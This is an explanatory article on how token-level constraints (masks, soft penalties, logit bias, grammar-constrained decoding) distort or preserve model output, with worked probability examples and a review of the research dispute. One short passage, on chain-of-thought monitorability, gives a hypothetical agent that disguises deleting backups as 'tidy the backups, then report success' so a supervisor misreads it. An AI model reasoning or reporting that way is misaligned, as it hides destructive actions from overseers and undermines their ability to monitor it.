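# How Token-Level Constraints Affect Coherence and Reasoning in Long Generated Text

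## What a token-level constraint does during generation

A token-level constraint is a rule that forbids or penalises some of the tokens a language model could write next. Tokens are the units a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Developers use these constraints to make output fit a file format, to keep certain words or letters out of it, to stop a model repeating itself, or to hold it to one language. The rule acts on one token at a time, but the people who set it usually care about the whole text, such as whether an essay is coherent or a calculation is correct. Researchers disagree about how much these constraints harm coherence and reasoning in long text, and about whether the constraints cause the harm that people have measured.

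### One token at a time

A language model has a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary, which in recent models has a hundred thousand entries or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score (a logit) for every entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. A separate program, the sampler, then picks a token. It can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling in the strict sense) or always take the most likely token (greedy choice). The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) therefore write the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it.

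Ordinary generation never revises a token it has already chosen. If the sampler picks "an" instead of "a", then "mess" becomes an unlikely next word, even if it suited the sentence before. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives an example. A 560-million-parameter model, BLOOMZ, continued the prompt "A number:" with "one" and stopped. When the token that ends a text was blocked until prompt and answer together reached ten tokens, the model wrote "one thousand, nine hundred and ninety-four", so a rule about length alone also changed the number.

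### Masks, penalties and instructions

A token mask sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Constrained decoding generates text with a token mask at every step, or in one part of the output. *Constrained Decoding*, a guide to the XGrammar software package, describes the mask as a list of ones and zeros as long as the vocabulary. The software replaces the score of each forbidden token with minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero.

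In an example from Hugging Face, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, completed "In a word, the cake is a bit of a" with "mess". When the sampler could no longer use "mess", the model completed it with "surprise". The probabilities below are invented for illustration and, for simplicity, divided among only five tokens. The constraint here applies to "mess" and "disaster".

| Next token | Model's probability | After a token mask | After a soft penalty of 2 |
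|---|---|---|---|
| mess | 0.40 | 0 | 0.12 |
| disaster | 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 |
| surprise | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| joke | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| letdown | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Before the mask, the permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. This total is the allowed mass, written Z. The mask divides each permitted token's probability by Z, so "surprise" rises from 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57. The ratios among permitted tokens do not change, so "surprise" remains twice as likely as "joke".

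The lower Z is, the more a mask intervenes at a given step. When Z is close to 1, the model would almost always have written a permitted token anyway, so the mask has little effect. At 0.35, the mask blocks, about two times in three, the token the model would have written. At zero, no permitted token is left, and the software has to stop or backtrack.

The effects of these interventions multiply over a long text. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Decoding* that the probability of a complete constrained answer is the model's own probability for that answer divided by the product of the Z values at each step, where Z is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens. If Z is 0.99 on each of a thousand steps, the product is about 0.00004. Z values differ between texts, so the mask raises the probability of some compliant texts more than others. Exact conditioning,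 which restricts the model's distribution over whole texts to the compliant ones and rescales it once, would raise them all by the same factor.

A soft penalty lowers a token's score without forbidding it. The last column of the table subtracts 2 from the scores of "mess" and "disaster", which divides their odds relative to any other token by about 7.4. The sampler would still pick "mess" roughly one time in eight. OpenAI offers developers this control through logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the software adds to the score of any token they choose. In one of the company's examples, a bias against "pot" steers a sentence about making soup towards "saucepan". A bias of −100 is large enough to ban a token in practice, much as a mask does.

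Soft constraints are preferable because context can override them. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) presents a sampler that suppresses the stock phrases of machine-written prose, with a strength setting *s* between 0 and 1. The sampler multiplies the probability of a phrase's first token by 10 to the power −10*s*. A writer can use it to discourage "tapestry" in general and still get the word when asking for an essay about tapestries. At full strength, the sampler blocks the phrase altogether.

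Telling a model in the prompt to avoid a word changes its input, which shifts every distribution from the first token on. The model can then build a sentence that doesn't need the word, but it can also use the word anyway. A mask guarantees that banned tokens never appear, but it isn't part of the model's input. The network computes its scores as though every token were allowed, and the ban affects later predictions only through the tokens that end up in the text.

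Commercial products often combine a format request with a mask. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, which documents a formatting feature of the company's Claude models, turning on the mask also adds a prompt that explains the expected format. Comparing this output with free text therefore measures the effect of both changes together. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separate the two by timing. A format request can hurt performance before generation begins, while a mask can do so only during generation.

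### The constraints in use

The most common masks enforce a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are well formed. Many of these grammars describe JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. A developer specifies the required fields in a JSON schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company's software converts this schema into a grammar and, after each token, uses the grammar to work out which tokens the mask should allow next. If the schema requires a single field called "value" that holds a number, an opening brace is valid at the start, but a second one is not valid after the model has written `{"val`.

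*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) formally defines a token as permitted if some legal ending can still be reached after it, even if the model is very unlikely to write that ending.

Nguyen and colleagues use "format constraint" for a mask that enforces only the shape of the output. A validity constraint also rules out answers of the wrong type or length, such as a word when the answer should be an integer. A reasoning constraint restricts the steps the model takes to reach its answer.

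Banning words or letters does not require a grammar. In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using the obvious clues. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) used a mask to enforce the Italian version on two models. Melcer and colleagues had a model write lipograms, texts that avoid a chosen letter. One prompt was for a history of artificial intelligence without the letter A, so the mask had to exclude every token containing that letter.

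Repetition bans depend on what the model has already written. A strict ban prevents any sequence of a chosen length, such as two tokens, from occurring twice. Hugging Face warns that an article about New York may then be able to use the city's name only once. A repetition penalty is milder and lowers the score of every token that has already occurred, including tokens in the prompt by default.

Small multilingual models sometimes switch to a language the user didn't request. Masking tokens by script can force the output language. The tokenizer in *CHERRY* (2026), a project that adds Korean tokens to an inherited multilingual vocabulary, contains 2,015 tokens made up entirely of foreign scripts, including 839 Chinese, Japanese and Korean ideographs and 729 Cyrillic tokens. The software that runs the model can mask scripts irrelevant to the request, but it always exempts digits, spaces and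 code symbols because a Korean answer may well include a Python program.

A watermark is a statistical signature that lets a detector recognise machine-written text. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into two lists at each step, and adds a bonus to the scores of the tokens on one list. Stricter versions forbid the tokens on the other list. The division doesn't depend on meaning, so an apt word can be on either list.

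Some researchers also block words inside a model's reasoning. A typical target is "Wait", which many models write when they start to check or revise a step. Blocking it may shorten the reasoning, and it lets researchers test whether the word contributes to the reasoning.

### Why words and tokens fit badly

The mask bans tokens rather than words, and one word usually has several token spellings. A vocabulary may have separate entries for "time" with and without a leading space, and more for capitalised versions. OpenAI cautions that a word can reappear with different capitalisation, or as a sequence of smaller tokens, even after a developer has biased both common forms to −100. Other words have no token of their own, so there is no single entry to forbid. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which one tokenizer splits into "O", "str", "ich" and "es".

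Conversely, one token can begin many words. If a vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", as in an example from Paech and colleagues, banning "cat" to block "catatonic" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

In the worst case in the Taboo study, the forbidden list for one card included *per la miseria*, an Italian exclamation. Candussio and colleagues banned every token that shared a beginning with the stem of a forbidden word, and *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") are among the most common words in Italian. The phrase therefore led to a ban on 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles and unrelated words such as *larghezza* ("width"). That is under one per cent of the 262,145-token vocabulary, but the percentage understates the effect because Italian prose needs some of those tokens in nearly every sentence. Z would reflect this loss better than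 a count of banned tokens, which ignores how often each token is needed.

Backtracking avoids much of this unintended damage. The software lets the model write freely until a complete forbidden word appears, then returns to the word's first token, suppresses that token at that position only, and lets the model continue. Candussio and colleagues tested such a procedure alongside their fixed mask, and Paech and colleagues' sampler works in much the same way. Backtracking takes more computing time because the model has to write some passages more than once.

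### Constraints on a model that reasons

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model produces it as a separate stage, and users often see only the answer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes how the model first generates the reasoning token by token, then generates each token of the answer from the prompt, all of the reasoning, and the answer so far. A mask on the reasoning can therefore change the answer even if the answer itself is unconstrained.

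The effect of a mask depends on which part of the output it covers. In the Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues applied their fixed mask only to the description, which the prompt limited to 30 words, and left the reasoning unconstrained. OpenAI gives a sample schema that puts a field for reasoning steps before the answer field, so the visible chain of thought has to fit the grammar too.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if an observer can tell from it what the model is doing or about to do. It can be faithful without being monitorable. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server, and a mask prevents it from writing "delete" in its reasoning. The agent writes "tidy the backups, then report success", using "tidy" to mean "delete". This chain of thought is faithful because its steps lead to the deletion, but it isn't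 monitorable because a supervisor reading it would expect harmless housekeeping.

Conversely, an agent's stated reason can be unfaithful and still warn a supervisor of what the agent will do. For example, an agent may write that it will delete the backups because company policy requires it, when a stray remark in the prompt led to the decision and the policy played no part in the computation.

Melcer et al. argue that the mask itself distorts the text because it permits tokens regardless of whether they lead to a good ending, and that this distortion compounds as the text grows longer. By contrast, Nguyen et al. and Lee et al. argue that for structured output, the losses attributed to the mask come mostly from the format the prompt requests.

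## The case that local vetoes distort the whole text

Critics of masking compare it with a stricter standard, exact conditioning, which preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to compliant texts. A difference between masked and free text is weak evidence of distortion by itself, because any constraint changes what a model writes. They argue that masking deviates from exact conditioning in a predictable direction, and that the deviation grows with the length of the text.

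### What exact conditioning would produce

In rejection sampling, the model writes a complete text with no mask, the software discards it if it breaks the rule, and the process repeats until a text complies. This samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on the rule. If the model would write one compliant essay three times as often as another, rejection sampling also produces it three times as often.

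Discarded drafts waste computation. If P(C) is the total probability of all permitted texts, each free draft has a P(C) chance of complying, so the software needs 1/P(C) drafts on average. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote test scripts for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 free drafts satisfied the grammar.

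Melcer and colleagues point out that if every token has a small chance of an error, the chance of an error-free draft shrinks exponentially with length. At 1% per token, a thousand-token draft has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of containing no errors. Software that discards drafts with errors would therefore write about 23,000 drafts for each one it kept, whereas with a mask it writes only one.

### How masking departs from it

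Write p(y) for the model's probability of a text y. The mask divides by the allowed mass Z at every step, while exact conditioning divides only once. For a text of n tokens:

- masking gives a permitted text the probability p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ);
- exact conditioning gives it p(y) / P(C).

Masking therefore over-weights the text by a factor of P(C) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

P(C) is the same for every text, but the product of Z values varies. It is small for a text in which the mask often blocked what the model would have written, so masking inflates the probability of those texts most. The average of this product over masked texts is exactly P(C), provided that every masked text reaches a permitted ending. Texts with a below-average product therefore come out too often, and texts with an above-average product too rarely. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential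 Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by weighting each masked text by its product of Z values.

Exact conditioning can also be done token by token. Each step multiplies the model's probability for each permitted token by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would finish with a permitted text, then rescales the results. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls this chance the token's future validity. Masking leaves it out, in effect treating every permitted token as equally likely to lead to a permitted text. This omission is called myopia.

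Alpay and Senturk prove that masking and exact conditioning agree at a given point in a text only if every permitted token is equally likely to lead to a permitted text. In their example, the only permitted texts are "a" and "ba", and the model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. Its probability of then completing a permitted text is 0.1 after "a" and 0.01 after "b". Masking still starts with "b" 40% of the time because both openings are permitted. Exact conditioning multiplies each opening's probability by its probability of being completed correctly, giving 0.06 for "a" and 0.004 for "b", so it starts with "b" about 6% of the time.

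These results are theorems that hold for any model when the software samples tokens at the model's own probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues defend masks but start from the same formula, so both sides accept the algebra. Better engineering could not simply replace the mask with the exact calculation, because Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, the family that covers most programming languages. This means it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a logic puzzle, even for a toy model that ignores context.

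### Two examples small enough to check

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, imagine a model that writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The rule permits all 16 strings that start with 1 but only one that starts with 0, which is 00000. Exact conditioning gives each of the 17 permitted strings a probability of 1/17.

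Under the mask, both first digits are legal, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The mask then forces a 0 at every later step, so 00000 gets half the total probability. This is 8.5 times its proper share, which matches the formula. The string's Z values are 1, ½, ½, ½ and ½, which multiply to 1/16, and P(C) is 17/32, so dividing P(C) by that product gives 8.5. The mask never blocks a token in the other 16 strings. They split the remaining half equally, so each has a probability of 1/32, a little over half its proper share.

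The mask allows both options for the first digit, which is the choice that needed changing. It blocks tokens only from the second digit on, and by then only one string is left.

Melcer and colleagues use an even smaller example. The model writes two letters, each A or B, with all four pairs equally likely, and the rule bans AA. Exact conditioning gives each of the other three pairs a probability of one third. Masking moves all of AA's probability to AB, which rises to a half, and leaves BA and BB at a quarter each.

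That error is mild, but it becomes severe if the model almost never writes B after an A, say with a probability of only 0.0001. Exact conditioning then rarely starts with A, so AB has a probability of about 0.0001. Masking still starts with A half the time and then forces the B, so AB keeps its probability of a half, which is about 5,000 times too high. The error grows with the probability that the model assigns to the forbidden continuation. Ordinary prose has many points where one continuation is nearly certain, such as in names, idioms and set phrases.

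Greedy choice doesn't follow these formulas because it doesn't sample at random, but it can fail in the same way. If A is slightly more probable than B as the first letter, greedy choice with a mask always produces AB, even though the model gives AB a probability of about 1 in 20,000 and BA about 1 in 4.

### How much of the divergence comes from myopia

A mask can move text far from what the model would usually write without being myopic, because obeying a strict rule requires a large change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence separates the change the rule requires from any distortion caused by myopia. It is the average natural logarithm of how many times more likely a text is under one distribution than under another, taken over texts drawn from the first. It is measured in nats and is zero when the distributions are identical.

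*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives the divergence between the masked and free next-token distributions at a single step as −log Z. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker et al., 2026) adds these divergences over a text, averages the totals over masked texts, and calls the result a "projection tax".

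This total has two parts. The first is the divergence of exact conditioning from the free model, which is −log P(C) because exact conditioning makes every permitted text 1/P(C) times as likely as under the free model. No method that always obeys the rule can have a lower divergence. The second part is the divergence of masking from exact conditioning, which is the excess due to myopia.

In the 17-string example, the unavoidable part of the divergence is log(32/17), or 0.63 nats. Masking produces 00000 half the time, which makes that string 16 times as likely as it is under the free model. The other half of the time it produces a string whose probability hasn't changed, so the total divergence is half of log 16, or 1.39 nats. The remaining 0.75 nats, more than half of the total, come from myopia.

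| Example | Most inflated text | Exact conditioning | Masking | Unavoidable part (nats) | Excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 32 strings permitted | 00000 | 0.059 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| AA banned, all pairs equally likely | AB | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| AA banned, B very rare after A | AB | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.91 |

The excess depends more on which texts the rule forbids than on how much it forbids. Melcer and colleagues simulated a model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability, and drew 10,000 strings for each of several bans. Banning AAA and CCC produced an excess of about 0.016 nats. Banning AAA and AAC produced 0.043, although both rules forbid 2 of the 27 strings and have the same unavoidable part. AAA and AAC share their first two letters, so the mask moves the probability of both onto AAB, whereas banning AAA and CCC spreads it over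 four strings.

If Z is the same after every prefix and all permitted texts have the same length, every text has the same product of Z values. P(C) is the average of those products, so the over-weighting factor is exactly 1. This holds however harsh the mask is, so even a rule that blocks half the probability at every step causes no myopic distortion. A tiny product, such as the 0.00004 that comes from a thousand steps at 0.99, is not evidence of distortion unless it differs from the products of other permitted texts.

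### What happens over a long text

Differences in Z, the share of probability on permitted tokens, multiply across steps. If one permitted text has no vetoes and another has five, each leaving only 10% of the probability on permitted tokens, the mask inflates the second text's probability by a factor of 10⁵, or 100,000, relative to the first. Small differences also compound. Between two 1,000-token texts, one with a Z of 0.99 at every step and the other with 0.98, masking favours the second by a factor of about 26,000.

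Melcer and colleagues write that the amplification compounds exponentially for longer sequences. This is right as long as permitted texts differ in their vetoes, but it does not imply that the prose gets exponentially worse.

Suppose the task in the 17-string example called for ten independent strings in a row. Masking would make a text of ten copies of 00000 about two billion times too likely (8.5 to the tenth power), and the excess divergence would grow from 0.75 to 7.5 nats. A reader would notice a smaller effect. About five of the ten strings would be 00000, whereas exact conditioning would give fewer than one on average, and the tenth string would be no more distorted than the first. When vetoes are independent, the number of oddities grows in proportion to length, while the error in the whole text's probability grows exponentially.

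A long text gets progressively worse only if an early distortion makes later ones more likely. This can happen because the constraint rules out every good continuation, or because the model continues flawed text with more flawed text.

### Dead ends

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, had a LLaMA model continue "The Fed says" without using words of more than five letters. When a token mask enforced the rule, the model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" in one continuation and had no sensible way to continue. In another, it got as far as "infl" in "inflation", then added a hyphen and a space to get around the limit.

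The mask allowed these words to start. "Mortg" has five letters, so it breaks no rule, and the software could still legally end the word there. But the model gives almost all its probability to completing it as "mortgage". Exact conditioning would have lowered the probability of "mortg", and probably of "30-yr fixed", because so few of the model's continuations from there use only short words. When Lew and colleagues approximated exact conditioning, the model wrote about the Fed buying debt, in complete short words. These few short samples were picked as illustrations, so they show the mechanism but not how often it occurs.

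Lipkin and colleagues use a very low Z to detect dead ends, where only a few improbable tokens can continue the text. But this signal comes late. In the mortgage sentence, no difficulty arose until the model had written "mortg", and ordinary generation cannot delete a token. A writer who knew the rule would have changed the wording several words earlier.

A model can also reach a dead end while legal tokens remain. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that keeps writing opening braces in JSON. Each brace is legal because a closing brace could still follow, but generation stops at the token limit with the object unfinished and invalid. The usual guarantee that masked output obeys the grammar therefore covers only texts that end before the limit. Dang and colleagues prevent this failure by masking any token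 that would leave too few tokens for a legal ending.

Choosing tokens without looking ahead may also lengthen texts that do finish. In tests with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Özgü and colleagues found that a small correction for future validity cut the average time per output from 2.97 to 2.52 seconds, even though it takes extra computation. They suspect the correction avoids the longer endings that a plain mask forces on the model.

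### How large the gap is on real models

Masking can produce texts that exact conditioning would almost never choose. Nie and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write balanced brackets, up to 16 symbols long and nested at most three deep. The total variation distance between masking and exact conditioning was 0.996, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. But this is an extreme task for the model, which wrote a valid string without the mask about once in ten million attempts. On small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, which is still a large bias for the kind of output that masks are most often used for.

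Özgü and colleagues found smaller gaps with Mistral-7B-Instruct. On 14 grammars for short logical formulas, with outputs of at most 80 tokens, the divergence between exact conditioning and masking ranged from 0.006 to 0.52 nats and averaged about 0.16. On four database queries of up to 200 tokens, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 nats. These figures probably understate the problem, because they cover only valid texts that the unconstrained model wrote in 1,000 attempts. The texts whose probability masking inflates most are ones that the unconstrained model rarely writes, so most of them would be missing.

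Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that the divergence of masked output from exact conditioning did not shrink as Llama-3.1-8B wrote more SQLite scripts. This bias made the scripts less useful for their purpose, fuzzing, which feeds a program varied inputs to expose bugs. The masked scripts exercised less of SQLite's code than scripts from a sampler closer to exact conditioning.

All these outputs were short and in formal languages. No one has measured the excess across a masked essay or a long chain of thought, where there are far too many possible texts to list. The case that local vetoes distort long prose rests on the multiplication argument and two further assumptions, neither of which has been proved.

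### From odd probabilities to bad prose

One assumption is that the texts favoured by exact conditioning are better. This is plausible when the model writes well without a constraint, because the probabilities it assigns to permitted texts then reflect grammar, relevance and style. Loula and colleagues report some support from tasks such as writing database queries and data-science code, where the methods closest to exact conditioning tended to score best.

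The assumption can fail for long texts. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer in 100 tokens or in 1,000, and that Z is 0.99 at every step. Masking preserves this even split, but exact conditioning cuts the long answer's probability to about one in 8,500, because a short draft has fewer chances to break the rule. Someone who wanted the long answer would prefer the masked model. Fixing the length in advance removes this problem, but the example still shows that distance from exact conditioning measures bias, and only indirectly quality.

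The other assumption is that an unlikely beginning leads to an unlikely continuation. Reddy and colleagues argue that when a mask forces a model to write a series of improbable tokens, such as the braces and quotation marks of JSON, those tokens can change what it writes next, including the answer.

The paper's example is the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, where the model may write only a JSON object with the final answer. Z was close to zero for the early tokens, and the model then wrote the wrong answer, 27, which it had given a probability of 0.46. When it wrote a free draft before filling in the JSON, it gave nearly all the probability to the correct answer, 14. But 27 is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step in the calculation. It's more likely that the model failed because it had no room for the last steps, which the draft provided, so the example can't show that the braces did any harm.

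Forced punctuation is also a different problem from myopia, although both raise Reddy and colleagues' total. If every permitted answer must begin with the same brace, and the model gives that brace a probability of 0.001, the step adds an unavoidable 6.9 nats to the divergence. Because the low Z is common to every permitted text, P(C) shrinks by the same factor and the over-weighting doesn't change. Exact conditioning would force the same brace, so if such an unusual beginning does harm the answer, a less myopic sampler would not prevent it.

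The best evidence that models continue badly from bad text comes from a test that did not mask any tokens. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched common words to numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, since a model trained to predict the most likely next token will predict more mistakes after a text full of them.

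A masked model is in a similar position when its context contains its own "infl- ation" or a word forced on it by a veto. If it treats the clumsy passage as a sign of what kind of text it is writing, one veto could lower the quality of everything after it, and the effect would be greatest in long texts. This is conjecture, because the errors in the experiment were wrong sums, and awkward but accurate wording may not have the same effect. Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before they answer, so any such decline should be weakest in the reasoning models that now handle most long tasks.

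## The case that the mask is blamed for other costs

Defenders of masking accept that it departs from exact conditioning. But exact conditioning usually takes too much computation, so they compare the model with the mask to the same model without it, since those are the options a developer has. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a question has one correct answer and the mask permits it, turning the mask on can't make that answer less likely, as long as the prompt and the reasoning stay the same. They conclude that the losses other researchers measured came mostly from changes to the prompt and output format that were made along with the mask.

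### Why a mask cannot hurt a permitted answer

Take a prompt and a piece of reasoning that the model has already written, and let y* be the one string of tokens that counts as correct. Write Z₁ to Zₙ for the allowed mass at each step on the way to y*. If the mask permits y*, the proof takes two lines:

- the masked model writes y* with probability p(y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ);
- no Z is greater than 1, so this is at least p(y*).

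Because y* is the only correct answer, its probability equals the model's expected accuracy. The mask raises that accuracy if, at some step in generating y*, it forbids a token the model might have produced. Otherwise, accuracy stays the same.

Suppose the answer to an arithmetic problem is 28. The model starts with "28" 90% of the time and "27" the other 10%, and after "28" it adds ".00" one time in three. If the grader accepts only "28", the unconstrained model's accuracy is 60%. A mask that permits only whole numbers blocks ".00", so Z at that step is two thirds and accuracy rises to 0.6 / (2/3), or 90%. These numbers are invented, but Nguyen and colleagues report the same correction, from 28.00 to 28, in their tests on school mathematics.

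The proof rests on several assumptions:

- the prompt and the reasoning are identical with and without the mask;
- the mask permits the correct answer;
- at every step the model gives some permitted token a probability above zero;
- exactly one string counts as correct;
- the software samples at the model's own probabilities.

Most of Nguyen and colleagues' tests used greedy decoding, which violates the last assumption, but a similar guarantee still holds. Under greedy decoding, a mask changes nothing until it forbids the model's top token. If the model's unmasked answer was correct and permitted, each of its tokens was a permitted top token, so the masked model writes the same answer. The mask therefore never loses a correct answer that it permits. It may not add any, though, because raising the probability of y* from 20% to 30% doesn't change the output if a wrong answer's tokens are still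 more likely.

### How both results can be true

Masking makes no permitted text less likely than it was without the mask, but it raises some far more than others.

Suppose the correct answer in the earlier example of five binary digits is 10000. Its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask, so the mask has done no harm relative to the unmasked model, which is the baseline defenders use. Critics compare the mask with an ideal sampler that conditions exactly on the same rule, which would raise the probability to 1/17.

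The example also shows a weakness in the defenders' accounting. The free model breaks the rule in 15 of 32 cases, and the masked model writes 00000 in all 15. Accuracy is the same because malformed answers and well-formed wrong answers both score zero. The difference matters to users, though, because software can reject a malformed answer and ask again but will act on a well-formed wrong one.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, separately counts outputs that fit the schema but are wrong. In tests on three small models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters), their share of all outputs rose from 49.5% with a JSON request alone to 88.9% with a mask. In one case, a masked model was asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo and wrote a valid calendar entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

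### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Under the theorem, the size of the gain depends on which of Nguyen and colleagues' three kinds of constraint the mask enforces. A format constraint corrects little once the model follows the format without it. A validity constraint blocks more wrong continuations on the way to y*, which lowers the Z values and increases the gain.

One task is to join the last letters of four names. For "Selina Tasha Jarrod Maddy", a model correctly listed a, a, d and y, then wrote "aaday". With a mask that required exactly four letters, it wrote "aady". The mask ruled out the five-letter answer, which contradicted the model's own reasoning, without specifying which four letters were correct.

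A constraint on reasoning breaks the assumption of identical reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues consider three cases. If the mask excludes all good reasoning and the correct answer, accuracy is zero. If it permits only good reasoning followed by the correct answer, accuracy is perfect. If it permits some good reasoning and some bad, the theory makes no prediction. Only the third case is realistic, because writing a mask for either of the others requires already knowing which reasoning works.

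Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the word "Wait" appears in a third of its correct attempts and half of its wrong ones. If a mask forbids "Wait", the attempts without the word keep at least their old probability, so at least 40% of attempts will be correct and at least 20% will be wrong. The remaining 40% depends on what the model writes in place of "Wait". Those attempts could all be right or all be wrong, so accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

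The three cases leave out the possibility that a mask keeps every good line of reasoning and removes only bad ones. Adding up the two-line proof over all the good lines shows that accuracy could not fall in that case. But a ban on a common word would probably block at least one route to the right answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a mild reasoning constraint by forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step". It helped in most of their tests, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points. They accept that there is generally no way to predict whether such a constraint will help.

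### When the mask excludes good answers

The assumption that the mask permits the correct answer is easy to break by accident. Many models put JSON inside a code fence, a pair of markers that separates code from ordinary text. If the grader accepts fenced JSON but the mask forbids the opening marker, the mask rules out answers that would have been marked correct. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee then fails. Masks for programming languages are harder to get right because they have to recognise every valid program. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), masks that wrongly rejected some valid code reduced the share of working programs by up to 97%.

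A mask can also permit the right characters but forbid the tokens the model would normally use to write them. For example, a model may have a single token for a quotation mark and the comma after it, while the grammar treats them as separate units. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy, and proposes masks that interfere as little as possible with the model's usual tokens.

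Many tasks have more than one acceptable answer, and the theorem then protects only the versions the mask permits. This may explain a result in Ray's calendar test that seems to contradict the theorem. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced a valid entry every time, with or without the mask, yet the mask cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Ray does not identify the cause, but if the prompts and software were otherwise the same, the mask must have blocked tokens that the checker would have accepted, perhaps by fixing the spacing or field order.

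The guarantee is weaker still for open-ended prose. An essay prompt has countless good answers, each with a tiny probability, so the total probability of good essays matters more than whether a particular one has become more likely. A mask that permitted every good essay could not lower that total. A ban on a word or letter can, because it excludes good essays along with bad ones, and the same is true of a mask that keeps some good reasoning and some bad.

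Even one-word answers can become less accurate when the best word is forbidden. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The researchers find this encouraging for filtering prohibited words, since the models usually kept the right meaning. The result also shows how much accuracy can fall when the mask forbids the words requested in the prompt.

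Lee and colleagues also attribute most of the loss to the prompt, but only for constraints on presentation. They warn against extending that conclusion to code or function calls, where the output must satisfy the constraint to be correct.

### Unequal prompts

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the best-known dispute over whether masks cause the losses that researchers have measured. It compared free text with JSON and other formats on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning and that stricter ones generally do more harm.

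In November 2024, the software company .txt (also written dottxt) published Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, a reply to Tam and colleagues. The company has a commercial interest in the question because it offers an API that constrains model output to a schema, but its main criticism is easy to check against the prompts. *Say What You Mean* reproduces one of Tam and colleagues' prompts for the last-letter task. That prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. The free-text prompt described the expected answer explicitly.

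Kurt also shows that measured accuracy depends heavily on the grader. On one set of recorded free-text answers, a strict search pattern marked 35% correct, the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers marked 57%, and a looser pattern marked 61%. A lenient grader already accepts many badly formatted answers, so a mask that fixes formatting can improve the score less. But unreadable answers can't explain the whole loss in accuracy. In Tam and colleagues' tests, only 0.15% of Llama 3 8B's JSON answers on this task failed to parse, yet the model scored 38 points lower in JSON than in free text.

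Kurt gave Llama 3 8B the same JSON prompt with and without a mask, and accuracy was 77% and 73% respectively. This supports the claim that the mask did no harm, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. The test had 150 questions, so the difference is about six answers, and Kurt gives no margin of error. The mask also required four capital letters, so it constrained validity as well as format.

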